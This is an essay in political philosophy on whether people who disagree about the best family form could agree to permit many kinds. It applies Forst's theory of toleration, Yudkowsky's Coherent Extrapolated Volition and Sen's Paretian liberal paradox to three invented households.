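# Could people who disagree about the best family agree to permit them all? Extrapolated values and liberal toleration

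## The question: agreeing on what to permit without agreeing on what is best

The toleration of family forms is a problem in political philosophy about which households a society should permit when its members disagree about which are good. Some people think spouses should have distinct roles and the husband should lead. Others think spouses should share the work and the authority. People also disagree about which unions count as families at all. European philosophers developed much of the theory of toleration during religious conflicts, and its terms fit the family fairly well.

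Extrapolated volition, a more recent idea from writing about artificial intelligence, is what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, reflection and self-understanding. It suggests a hopeful proposal, that people whose values were extrapolated this way might still disagree about the best family but agree to permit many kinds.

### Three households

Three invented households make the disagreement concrete.

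In the headship household, the husband earns the income and has the last word on large decisions, while the wife runs the home and brings up the children. Supporters deny that this ranks one spouse above the other. In 1998 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, approved an article on the family for its statement of faith. Its *Report of Committee on Baptist Faith and Message* (1998) describes husband and wife as equal in worth before God and different in responsibility. It says that he must provide for, protect and lead the family, and that she is to submit to his "servant leadership" and help him manage the household. It also says that a husband should take up headship humbly as a responsibility rather than demand it out of pride as a right.

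People can also argue for distinct roles without appealing to scripture. *Narratives and the Economics of the Family* (Akerlof and Rayo 2020) models families that care about both income and living up to a story. In its "protector narrative", the world is full of corrupting influences and purity deserves protection. Better-paid jobs bring more exposure to these influences, but most of the loss of purity comes with the first exposure. If both spouses took middling jobs, the family would therefore lose nearly all its purity for a moderate income. It does better with one spouse in a well-paid, exposed job and the other sheltered at home.

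In the sharing household, both spouses earn, and they share all the child care and housework. *Equally Shared Parenting*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes couples who reject the belief that mothers are more responsible for children than fathers are, or better suited to caring for them. These couples have to work at sharing equally, because job pressures and conventional images of motherhood push them towards an unequal split. Advocates profiled in ParentMap, a parenting magazine, ask both parents to take responsibility for child care, housework and earning, but do not insist on an exact half each.

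Supporters can point to the Council on Contemporary Families' *Mine and Yours, or Ours*, which looks at couples who divide housework about evenly. More than 40 per cent of partners share all or nearly all tasks equally, while 20 to 30 per cent share at most one and mostly do separate tasks. Sharing more tasks is associated with a better relationship for both men and women, but couples who already get on well may find sharing easier. ParentMap mentions research suggesting that equal sharing can increase friction between spouses.

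Akerlof and Rayo also describe a fulfilment narrative for this household, in which the world is full of opportunity and each person should pursue their own desires. In this household, fulfilment peaks at an intermediate job, so the family gains nothing by pushing its members into opposite roles, and both spouses can end up with the same job.

The wider household has two versions. In one, a grandmother, her grown children and their children live together and pool their money. In the other, three adults are partners to one another and raise children together. A supporter of either would say that more adults means more care for the young and the old, and that a household with several earners can survive a death or a lost job. A supporter of the partnered version would add that adults who freely promise to look after one another have made a family, however many of them there are. The Southern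 Baptist drafters denied this when they wrote that marriage cannot be "a flexible contract between consenting human beings". They did not object to the grandmother's household, since their article counts people related by blood as family.

### Which is best, and which may exist

A first-order ideal is a view about which family form or division of roles is best. Differences at this level are very large. Akerlof and Rayo used five questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to sort respondents into "modern" and "traditional" types. Modern types made up 92.4 per cent of respondents in Sweden, 65.3 per cent in the United States and 0.2 per cent in Egypt. The questions cover such things as whether divorce is ever justifiable and whether men have more right to scarce jobs. Two types are a crude sorting, and the wider household fits neither of the two stories well. (Akerlof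 and Rayo say themselves that other narratives exist.)

People within a single tradition also disagree. CBE International, an organisation of Christians who favour equality between the sexes, reads the same Bible as the Southern Baptists but wants spouses to share leadership according to gifts, expertise and availability. If they reach deadlock, neither spouse may impose a decision on the other. CBE International therefore disagrees with the Southern Baptists about the headship household, but it also holds that marriage joins a woman and a man, so both groups oppose the three partners.

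The five survey questions do not cover the second-order question of which households the law should allow, given that people will go on disagreeing about which is best. People reach second-order agreement when they agree on what to permit even though their first-order ideals still differ. This is possible because an answer to the first-order question does not settle the second-order one. A woman can believe that the headship household is best and also that the three partners down the road should be free to live as they do.

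The Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood's *Danvers Statement* (1988) comes close to this combination, though within a church. Its signatories object to "feminist egalitarianism" and predict destructive consequences if people neglect their principles. They also acknowledge that many who disagree are genuine evangelicals, whom they hope to persuade by teaching.

Other people think that the first-order answer does settle the matter. In June 2025, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention declared in the resolution *On Restoring Moral Clarity through God's Design for Gender, Marriage, and the Family* that law exists to recognise and uphold moral truth, and that lawmakers have a duty to legislate accordingly. People who hold this view can easily move from "this is the best family" to "the law should favour it". Second-order agreement would require giving them a reason not to make that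 move.

### What toleration involves

The political philosopher Rainer Forst analyzes that stopping point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry. He identifies three components of toleration.

The first component of toleration is objection, since a person tolerates only what they consider wrong or bad. The second is acceptance, which means the person also has reasons to leave the practice alone, and in the circumstances these outweigh the objection without removing it. The third is rejection, which applies when the reasons against a practice become stronger than the reasons for accepting it, so the person no longer tolerates it.

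Suppose a father in the sharing household objects to the headship household next door because he thinks it teaches the daughters to defer to men. He still accepts it because he thinks adults have a right to settle the terms of their own marriage. If the husband began to beat his wife, the father would no longer think this right was a strong enough reason to accept what happens next door, and he would want the police to come. So he sorts family practices into those he agrees with, those he thinks wrong but tolerable, and those he thinks intolerable.

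Supporters of headship would also call the police about violence in a family. The Danvers Statement deplores abuse in the family and says that submission never requires anyone to follow a human authority into sin. CBE International also condemns abuse, and adds that a hierarchical reading of headship sometimes leads to it. So neither side would permit violence. They disagree about whether headship itself makes violence more likely. That is partly a question of fact, so better knowledge might reduce the disagreement.

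Toleration differs from both indifference and approval. Forst remarks in a shorter essay, *Between Domination and Justice*, that people speak of tolerating an opinion or a smell only when something about it bothers them. A neighbour who never thinks about the headship household is indifferent to it, and one who thinks it a fine way to live approves of it, so neither has anything to tolerate. The proposal needs people who keep their objections and find that they have stronger reasons for restraint. Extrapolation might instead make people more permissive by dissolving their objections, which would be a change in their first-order ideals.

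Forst adds that toleration must be voluntary, so people who put up with a practice only because they cannot stop it are merely enduring it. A powerless minority can still be tolerant, provided it would leave others alone if it had power. A useful test of any agreement between the three households is therefore whether each would keep to it after winning an election.

People should give up some objections rather than merely refrain from acting on them. Forst discusses the racist who refrains from acting on his contempt, and who would count as more tolerant the stronger his contempt grew. Calling his restraint a virtue treats a prejudice as if it were a moral judgement. Likewise, a man who dislikes the grandmother's household only because the family is foreign needs to lose his prejudice rather than learn to tolerate them.

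Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent" concept, meaning that it does not itself provide the reasons for objection, acceptance or rejection. People must draw these reasons from their religion, morality or sense of what is prudent. So two people can both be tolerant in Forst's sense and still put the limit of toleration in quite different places.

### Four grades of permission

"Permit" is also ambiguous, because a society can permit a household in at least four ways. The partnered version of the wider household shows how much these ways differ.

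| Grade | What it means for three partners raising children |
|---|---|
| No punishment | Police and courts leave them alone |
| Legal recognition | The law treats all three as spouses, or as parents, with the rights that follow |
| Public support | Taxes, benefits and housing rules help them as they help married couples |
| Social respect | Neighbours, schools and employers treat them as a worthwhile kind of family |

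Suppose the other households discuss these three and all agree that they should not go to prison. The headship couple would go no further, because they believe that marriage joins one man and one woman and that the law should not treat any other union as marriage. The sharing couple would let all three adults be legal parents, but they doubt that three people can divide power fairly, and they oppose tax breaks that would encourage the arrangement. The grandmother wants the state to help every home with children, including this one, but she would rather not have the three to dinner. Her answer shows that accepting a higher grade does not require accepting the lower ones. For example, a state can pay a benefit for every child without recognising the adults' union, and neighbours can respect a family that has no legal recognition.

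The 2025 resolution shows the same split in a real political programme. On legal recognition, the Southern Baptist Convention called for overturning *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that opened marriage to same-sex couples throughout the United States. On public support, it asked for policies that support raising children in "intact, married families". It proposed no criminal penalty for people who live in other kinds of household, but it did want the government to restrain commercial surrogacy, so it would not permit every way of forming a family. It also told Southern Baptists to love all their neighbours, which asks them to respect people whose way of life they still object to.

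Forst's account of how tolerating parties relate to each other helps explain why the grades matter so much to those who receive them. Under what he calls the permission conception, a majority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as the minority keeps its difference private and accepts a lower standing. His example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which let French Protestants practise their religion under a Catholic crown. A society that stopped at "no punishment" would treat the three partners in much the same way. Under the respect conception, citizens who differ deeply about how to live still regard one another as political equals and look for common rules that all of them can accept. This makes it harder for a state to justify recognising some unions and refusing others. Under the esteem conception, each party also sees some value in the other's way of life. Many people who would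 grant equal rights to a household they think wrong could not honestly esteem it.

### The proposal as three claims

An example on LessWrong, a website that has hosted much of the discussion of extrapolation, illustrates extrapolated volition. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they knew. Self-knowledge can matter as much as facts. A man who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes he means well, might drop the idea if he saw how much of it came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

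Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree. He called the proposal Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which is also the title of the essay.

The other two terms describe kinds of agreement. A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps because breaking it would, for now, do it too much harm. Forst's example of this kind of toleration is the 1555 Peace of Augsburg between Catholic and Lutheran powers in Germany. An overlapping consensus is an agreement on political principles that each side supports for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. The term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. *Toleration or Learning through Ethical Collisions?* quotes a passage in which he asks how people with deeply opposed doctrines could all affirm one constitutional order.

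The proposal about families then comes to three claims:

1. People with extrapolated values would agree on a rule that permits many kinds of family, although their first-order ideals still differed.
2. The agreement would last, even if one side became strong enough to impose its own ideal.
3. The rule would not simply be one side's view.

The delegates who voted for the 2025 resolution cast doubt on the claim that agreement would arise, because their ideal includes a view about what law is for, and they might still hold that view after more knowledge and reflection. How much doubt depends on the grade of permission, since the resolution conflicts openly with equal recognition but hardly at all with "no punishment". Even if an agreement did arise, it could collapse. If the households had only a modus vivendi, a shift in numbers could remove the reason for keeping it.

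An agreement might last for centuries and still favour one side. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that the builders of such an AI should not impress their personal values on it. He also described himself as strongly individualistic, with painful memories of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. A rule that lets each household choose for itself is roughly what an individualist would have asked for at the start. The headship couple could fairly ask whether the rule came from extrapolating their own values or from someone else's values.

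## How extrapolation could turn disagreement into a permissive rule

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is about the aims of a powerful AI and mentions marriage only in passing, but it describes extrapolation in enough detail to apply it to the three households. In his example, which resembles the one about lemonade, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" to mean any procedure that works out a person's volition from facts about their mind.

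### What extrapolation changes

The procedure extrapolates what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

Fred's boxes illustrate the effect of knowing more. Some objections to other people's households also rest on factual beliefs. The headship couple may think that children with three parents do badly. Learning the facts should weaken their objection if that belief is false and strengthen it if it is true. But two couples could know everything about the effects of headship and still disagree about whether a husband ought to lead. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper on what AI developers should aim for, names gender roles as a value with no external benchmark to test it against.

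Thinking faster also includes thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. With more thought, a voter who wants to protect children from unstable homes might realise that the law he favours would break up some stable ones.

The wish to be a better person matters because people disown some of their own motives. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. A man is in a similar position if he wants the three partners punished because of a disgust he is ashamed of. But people also wish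 they were more devout or braver about their convictions, and extrapolation might make their objections firmer.

The procedure has to model how people would influence one another as they grew up together, because Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell. For the three households, this could mean decades of sharing a street and a school, or of quarrelling.

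He adds that a person's volition should include only the desires she would want it to include. She might therefore choose to exclude her meddlesome preferences, meaning those about how other people live, but she doesn't have to.

Extrapolation might also end an objection, leaving nothing to tolerate. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. More knowledge and a better character might have removed their disgust.

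The answers will often be unclear, and Yudkowsky proposes three measures of this, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. For example, a young woman's later view of headship may depend on whom she happens to marry. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a husband resents his wife's job while she has one and resents the lack of money when she doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree with it, at medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

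Yudkowsky thinks people who help one another should normally act only on extrapolated wishes the other person would readily accept if they were explained. He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition if that person had heard the argument and still disagreed. So nobody today could fairly cite the headship couple's extrapolated wishes against what the couple say.

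### When wishes cohere

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and no strong disagreement counters them. It is not a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

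The AI needs more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to prevent something. Yudkowsky supposes that our distant future selves will probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Forcing every couple into the headship household is the kind of steering that needs the most consensus.

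This asymmetry could also be used against unusual families. Yudkowsky says that the narrower the thing to be avoided, the less consensus is needed, and a ban on three-partner households rules out something quite narrow. A rule against persecuting such households is also preventive, so both sides could claim the lower standard of consensus.

He has another reason for expecting some wishes to cohere. In Belfast, he writes, Catholics and Protestants hated each other, and wishes like these cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Likewise, if supporters of headship and supporters of sharing wanted to suppress each other's households, their wishes would largely cancel out, while the wishes of people content to permit both would reinforce one another. This is probably the best case for expecting extrapolation to produce a permissive rule, but it assumes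 that people who love their neighbours will also want to permit their neighbours' households. The Southern Baptist resolution of 2025, for example, called for loving all neighbours and also for overturning same-sex marriage.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that after extrapolation 40 per cent of people think the headship household is best, 35 per cent the sharing household and 25 per cent the wider one. No group could impose its ideal on everyone, because most people would oppose it.

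Suppose also that 70 per cent would leave all three households unpunished. They include 22 of the 40, 23 of the 35 and all of the 25, so a majority of every camp supports the permissive rule. Another 20 per cent strongly object to permitting the three partners, and the last 10 per cent have no settled wish.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so this example uses an invented one. Each side's score is its percentage multiplied by the strength of its wish on a scale from 0 to 10. The opponents' score is doubled because coherence should be easier to block than to create. A rule coheres if the supporters' score minus the opponents' doubled score is above zero. The 70 per cent hold their wish with a strength of 4.

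| Strength of the objectors' wish | Rule permitting all three | Ban on the three partners |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 − 120 = 160 | 60 − 560 = −500 |
| 7 | 280 − 280 = 0 | 140 − 560 = −420 |
| 9 | 280 − 360 = −80 | 180 − 560 = −380 |

If the objectors' objections are mild, the permissive rule coheres. At a strength of 9, they block it, although supporters outnumber them more than three to one. The ban they want doesn't cohere at that strength either.

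Muddle changes the result again. Perhaps the objectors want the household banned but would be horrified to see police take its children away. If this halves the weight of their wish, the opposition falls from 360 to 180 and the permissive rule coheres after all. Even then, the ban would pass by 180 to 140 if the 70 per cent held their wish with a strength of only 1. The result also depends on the grade of permission, because many people who would not mind "no punishment" would strongly oppose legal recognition.

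Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on the proposal, gives a more encouraging example of how a few people's strong preferences can outweigh many people's weak ones. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. The three partners could hope for the same protection against neighbours who only mildly disapprove of them.

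But giving weight to the intensity of preferences can reward malice. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in a bargaining scheme that starts from a lottery in which any party could become dictator. If 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to ruin everyone else's lives, and could do far more harm than others could do good, they could demand enormous concessions for holding back. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody should start from such a lottery.

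The 2004 rules are also less firm than the example suggests. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes his rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", optional features that humanity might choose for a pleasant place to live. He worried that they would make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. People should have to compromise over rules, he thought, but a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. Another optional feature would have the AI set a few background rules for everyone and not optimise the details of individual lives. That would suit all three households, but Yudkowsky calls such features guesses and leaves them out of the starting design.

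### Leaving families alone, or protecting them

When the objectors' wish has a strength of 9, neither rule coheres and the AI does nothing about the three partners. To an observer, this may look the same as a permissive rule.

Arbital's pizza example shows the difference. Extrapolated people might agree that they do not want an AI to destroy them to make paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent that destruction and let people choose their own toppings, because they share no coherent wish about toppings for it to act on. LessWrong's page on the proposal quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point, that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people want and keep acceptable options open where their wishes could settle on any of several outcomes.

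Suppose a town council starts evicting households with three partners. If the AI had left families alone only because people's wishes about them didn't cohere, it would have no reason to stop the council. It would have a reason if people coherently wanted many kinds of family to exist, and only this case is second-order agreement. In the first case, people haven't agreed to permit these households, so the three partners are safe only until someone with power acts against them.

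Pizza is also an easy case because one person's topping doesn't have to affect another's slice. It isn't clear what leaving people alone would mean in marriage law. A state either registers the three partners as spouses or it does not. If the AI keeps the present law, it preserves whatever the last winning side enacted. If it abolishes legal marriage to avoid favouring anyone, the headship couple lose a status they value. When one of the three partners dies, somebody has to decide who inherits and who brings up the children.

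Arbital considers a case where two people want juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind they both like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind. The helper might flip a coin to decide who gets their preference, but few people would accept a coin toss to decide who counts as married.

Schools face the same difficulty. Teaching that all three households are equally good contradicts what the headship parents teach at home, and ranking the households contradicts what other parents teach. Even a school that avoids the subject must decide which adults may collect a child. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the practices that later generations might regard as crimes against humanity, so he does not assume that extrapolation would leave schools as they are.

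### Agreeing on a procedure while expecting to win

People had asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built a powerful AI. He first answered that they would probably fail as badly as anyone else and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined skilled and morally cautious programmers who still had al-Qaeda's values. They would destroy Israel and the United States and "subordinate women to men". They would also fear ruining the future of Islam through their own mistake.

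One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheist American Jew, who stands in for Yudkowsky, is writing such an AI. The question is what they could advise him to do so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. The others reply that he would never listen, and might misread the book if he did. They need advice general enough to correct errors that its followers cannot see, and they could persuade him to follow it only by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

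Yudkowsky thinks Muslim programmers would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had grown up further with humanity. They could not persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would ask him to include everyone. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to accept Islam. He would accept the same procedure but expect a very different result. He says he would even prefer that the programmers kept expecting Islam to triumph, because discovering that everyone will end up an atheist might tempt them to interfere.

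Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Both can agree to let an AI work out the answer from the evidence, even though neither would be satisfied with a figure halfway between theirs. The article acknowledges that it is easier to agree to this before the AI has produced an answer.

The programmers accept a procedure because they expect it to vindicate their view that men should rule women. They have not agreed to tolerate anyone. A headship couple and a sharing couple could agree to extrapolation for the same reason, each expecting the other to change their minds. Their agreement would not show what either couple would permit once they knew the result.

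Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) retell the story in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. In their version, the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's rational arguments and "discover that they agree on a single coherent extrapolated volition". They use it to illustrate what they see as Yudkowsky's assumption that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses our best selves would reject. They are right that neither side imposes its own morality, but in Yudkowsky's original the two sides never meet, and they agree on a method without knowing its result. Yudkowsky also accepts that the method might find that "humanity didn't want anything coherent", in which case he thinks the AI should not force an answer. So his story doesn't show that he expects fundamentalists and atheists to end up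 with the same values.

### Why Yudkowsky does not build in individual freedom

A simpler design would skip the collective decision and give each person what their own extrapolated self wants, within their own life. The three households would then be free to live in their own ways. Yudkowsky thinks this could be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point. A collective process can hand choices over to individuals, but in his view an individual process has no way to become collective, so any mistake the programmers made about how individuals may affect one another would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide at the outset who counts as an individual, and he uses infants to show how badly that could go.

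One questioner, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky had admitted that he might turn out to belong to a libertarian minority of 5 per cent and regret having thrown away a chance to free humanity. He had also admitted that a majority might vote to disenfranchise a minority. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner saw certain rights as inalienable whatever anyone thought, but that an AI could learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner answered that it should have power "not over me, but over themselves", and concluded that he must be a pure libertarian.

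The libertarian then objected that he wasn't imposing his views on anyone, because libertarianism means not imposing. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a process that allows coercion. He also said that if an individual process could become a collective one but not the reverse, he would recommend starting with the individual one. He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights, but he expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

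The argument assumes that mistakes can be undone. It is weaker than it looks, because a collective process can also make changes that nobody can undo. A majority that outlawed the wider household, for example, might write its ban into the successor process. Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who reviews the outcome and can only let it proceed or stop it, so the judge could not add a right to live in a household of three.

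Yudkowsky's starting design therefore gives the three households no right to live as they choose. Such a right would have to come from what people want, including people who now want to restrict it.

### Whether more extrapolation brings more agreement

If people's wishes do not cohere at first, Yudkowsky would let the AI extrapolate further, until their medium-distance wishes do. In *CEV*, a forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this could make disagreement worse. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat other people in much the same way from day to day. They differ more in how they vote and which charities they support, and most in how they would redesign the universe if they could. One person's ideal universe would usually be terrible to another. Extrapolation depends on what people would ideally want to be, so it brings out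 the beliefs on which they differ most. "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes," he writes, and he suggests first finding what people agree on and then extrapolating that.

The three households fit this pattern quite well. The headship husband and the sharing father may both bring soup to a sick neighbour, but would differ much more if asked to design marriage for the next thousand years. Readers of the post had some good replies, though. One suggested that extrapolation should ask how people would react to particular situations they expected to live through, which would leave less room for grand ideals. Another expected people with different visions to compromise rather than try to conquer one another, and thought extrapolating first would make this easier. A permissive rule mostly requires people's behaviour to converge, and a third reader pointed out that social life makes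 behaviour converge much faster than values.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more formal reason for hope. It mathematically models agents who are unsure what they value and can refine their values by reflection. Under broad conditions, this refinement turns zero-sum conflicts into ones where both sides can gain. It also widens the range of possible bargains, so that each side can expect more than before. For example, the headship couple and the three partners might at first fight over whether the state should call three people married. On reflection, the couple might find that they care mostly about what the word "marriage" means, while the partners might find that they care mostly about custody and inheritance. A civil contract under another name would then give each side more of what it wants. However, the result applies to rational agents for whom reflection takes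 almost no time or effort, and a better bargain may still be only a modus vivendi.

A more basic doubt is whether people's values would converge at all. The proposal in *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, does not require flourishing to have a coherent endpoint. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, go further and reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They argue that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They concede that careful versions of Yudkowsky's proposal admit great uncertainty about the result, but object that the proposal still treats our idealised wishes as truer than our actual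 ones.

Much of this criticism does not apply to second-order agreement, because people can reach it while still disagreeing about the best family. But they must agree on what to permit, which is also a moral question, and the Southern Baptist delegates may be as unlikely to change their minds about that as about headship.

Leibo and colleagues think that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together without shared foundations. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, a dispute that a society has to manage even if it never settles who is right. In practice, the three households might well live side by side in this way. But Leibo and colleagues also say that people may obey such institutions out of self-interest, habit or fear of the police, and those who do have not necessarily agreed to permit anything.

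People's wishes about the family might also cohere largely by sex rather than within the three camps. Wives in headship and sharing households might both want it to be easy to leave a marriage, while their husbands want it to be hard. The split into 40, 35 and 25 per cent would hide this, because it sorts people only by their ideal household. If men and women opposed each other strongly enough, neither group's wish would cohere, and the AI would leave the marriage laws as it found them, including any that men had written to suit themselves.

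## When people care how other families live

If people cared only about their own households, they could easily agree to permit many kinds of family. The headship couple and the sharing couple would each live as they preferred, with no reason to interfere with the other. Agreement is difficult when people have meddlesome preferences, which are preferences about how others live. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that such preferences can make personal freedom conflict with the seemingly harmless principle of giving people what they unanimously want.

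### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts with small matters, such as whether your walls are pink or white. If you prefer pink, society should let you have it, even if most of the community would like your walls white. It should also let you sleep on your back or your belly, whatever your neighbours want. Sen turns this idea into a very weak condition and examines its consequences.

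Suppose a society needs a procedure that takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces a single ranking for society. Sen's theorem, which Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, explain informally, involves three conditions:

- The procedure must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
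- At least two people must each have a pair of options that they alone decide between, whichever way their preference goes. Sen called this minimal liberalism.

Any procedure that meets all three conditions will sometimes produce a cycle, in which a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a, leaving society with no best option.

Sen's example used a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The law professor Howard Chang retells it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). A prude doesn't want to read the book, but the thought of a lewd man enjoying it distresses him so much that he would rather read it himself. The lewd man wants to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

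### The proof with two households

A traditionalist and an egalitarian live next door, and each must choose traditional roles (T) or egalitarian roles (E) at home. The traditionalist's choice is written first, so TE means that each lives by their own ideal, and ET means that each lives by the other's.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalist | TT | ET | TE | EE |
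| Egalitarian | EE | ET | TE | TT |

The traditionalist and the egalitarian are both extremely meddlesome. He would give up headship in his own home to bring it to the house next door, and she would give up equality in her home to bring it to his.

The proof takes three steps:

1. TE and TT differ only in the egalitarian's household, so she decides between them. She prefers TE, so society ranks TE above TT.
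2. TT and ET differ only in the traditionalist's household, so he decides. He prefers TT, so society ranks TT above ET.
3. Both people prefer ET to TE, so the Pareto principle ranks ET above TE.

Society therefore ranks TE above TT, TT above ET, and ET above TE, which is a cycle. It also ranks TE above EE, because the traditionalist has a right to choose TE over EE, so each of the four options ranks below another.

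If the two made their own choices, they would end up at TE, because whatever the other does, the traditionalist does better with T and the egalitarian does better with E. Yet both would prefer to swap. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side's best choice leads to a result that both like less than the swap.

Salles and Zhang use the same four-option structure for Sen's book and date that version to a 1996 paper by Salles. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already described society's options as combinations of separate choices in 1974, and had given each person rights over options that differ only in that person's own choice.

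The traditionalist may call service what the egalitarian calls subordination, but their conflict may not be just a misunderstanding. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently, and found that rights could still conflict with the Pareto principle.

Redefining freedom doesn't remove the problem either. In Philip Pettit's republican account, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, which may appeal to those worried about wives depending on their husbands' goodwill. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox.

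### How much meddling it takes

In the swap, two families each live in a way they think wrong in order to correct the other, which is ridiculous. Probably few people care that much about how their neighbours live, and a little algebra shows how much they would have to care.

Let o be the weight each person gives to having their own household in the form they think best. Let m be the weight they give to the other household having that form. (Treating a household as one person is a simplification, because a husband and wife may disagree about their own home.)

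| | TT | ET | TE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalist | o + m | m | o | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | m | o | o + m |

Mutual permission, TE, gives each of them o, and the swap gives each of them m, so both prefer permission exactly when o is greater than m. If m is greater, both prefer the swap, and their rankings are the ones in the proof. If only one of them cares more about the neighbour's home than their own, they don't both prefer the swap, so their rights can determine the outcome, TE.

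Even when o is greater than m, neither household likes permission best, because the traditionalist prefers TT and the egalitarian prefers EE. If they fought for control of both households with even odds, each could expect (o + m)/2, which is less than o exactly when o is greater than m. So the same condition makes permission better than an even fight, although a household that was confident of winning might prefer to fight.

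Small preferences also add up. Suppose the three partners together put a weight of 100 on living together, and each of 200 neighbours puts a weight of only 1 on stopping them. In a simple sum, the neighbours outweigh the partners by 200 to 100, even if each neighbour cares far more about their own home than about the three partners.

Chang discusses a harsher case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's satisfaction, might favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real people's hatreds are never intense enough to produce this result. Chang answers that the hatred need not be intense if enough people share it and the victims are few enough.

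### Letting people trade their rights

Gibbard's solution was to let people give up their rights when everyone would gain. In the example, the traditionalist has a right to choose TT over ET. But if he used it, the egalitarian could use her right to move from TT to TE, which he likes less than ET. Under Gibbard's rule, he therefore counts as having waived his right. The egalitarian likewise counts as having waived her right to choose EE over ET, because the traditionalist could respond by moving from EE to TE. Nothing now beats ET, so the households swap.

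Gibbard thought it might be too paternalistic to stop people from making bargains they all want. Sen objected that this approach always sacrifices personal rights and never the Pareto principle. Chang defends Gibbard by arguing that meddlesome preferences prevail here only because the rights holders care more about how others live than about how they live themselves. A liberal who respects their choices should let them trade.

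The trade between families would be very hard to enforce. Sen pointed out that the lewd man couldn't be sure the prude would read the book once he had it. The traditionalist would have to check for years whether the wife next door deferred to her husband. Chang regards such problems as practical and says they don't show that the trade would be bad if it could happen. He may be right, but the three households are looking for a rule they can live under, so practical problems matter a great deal to them.

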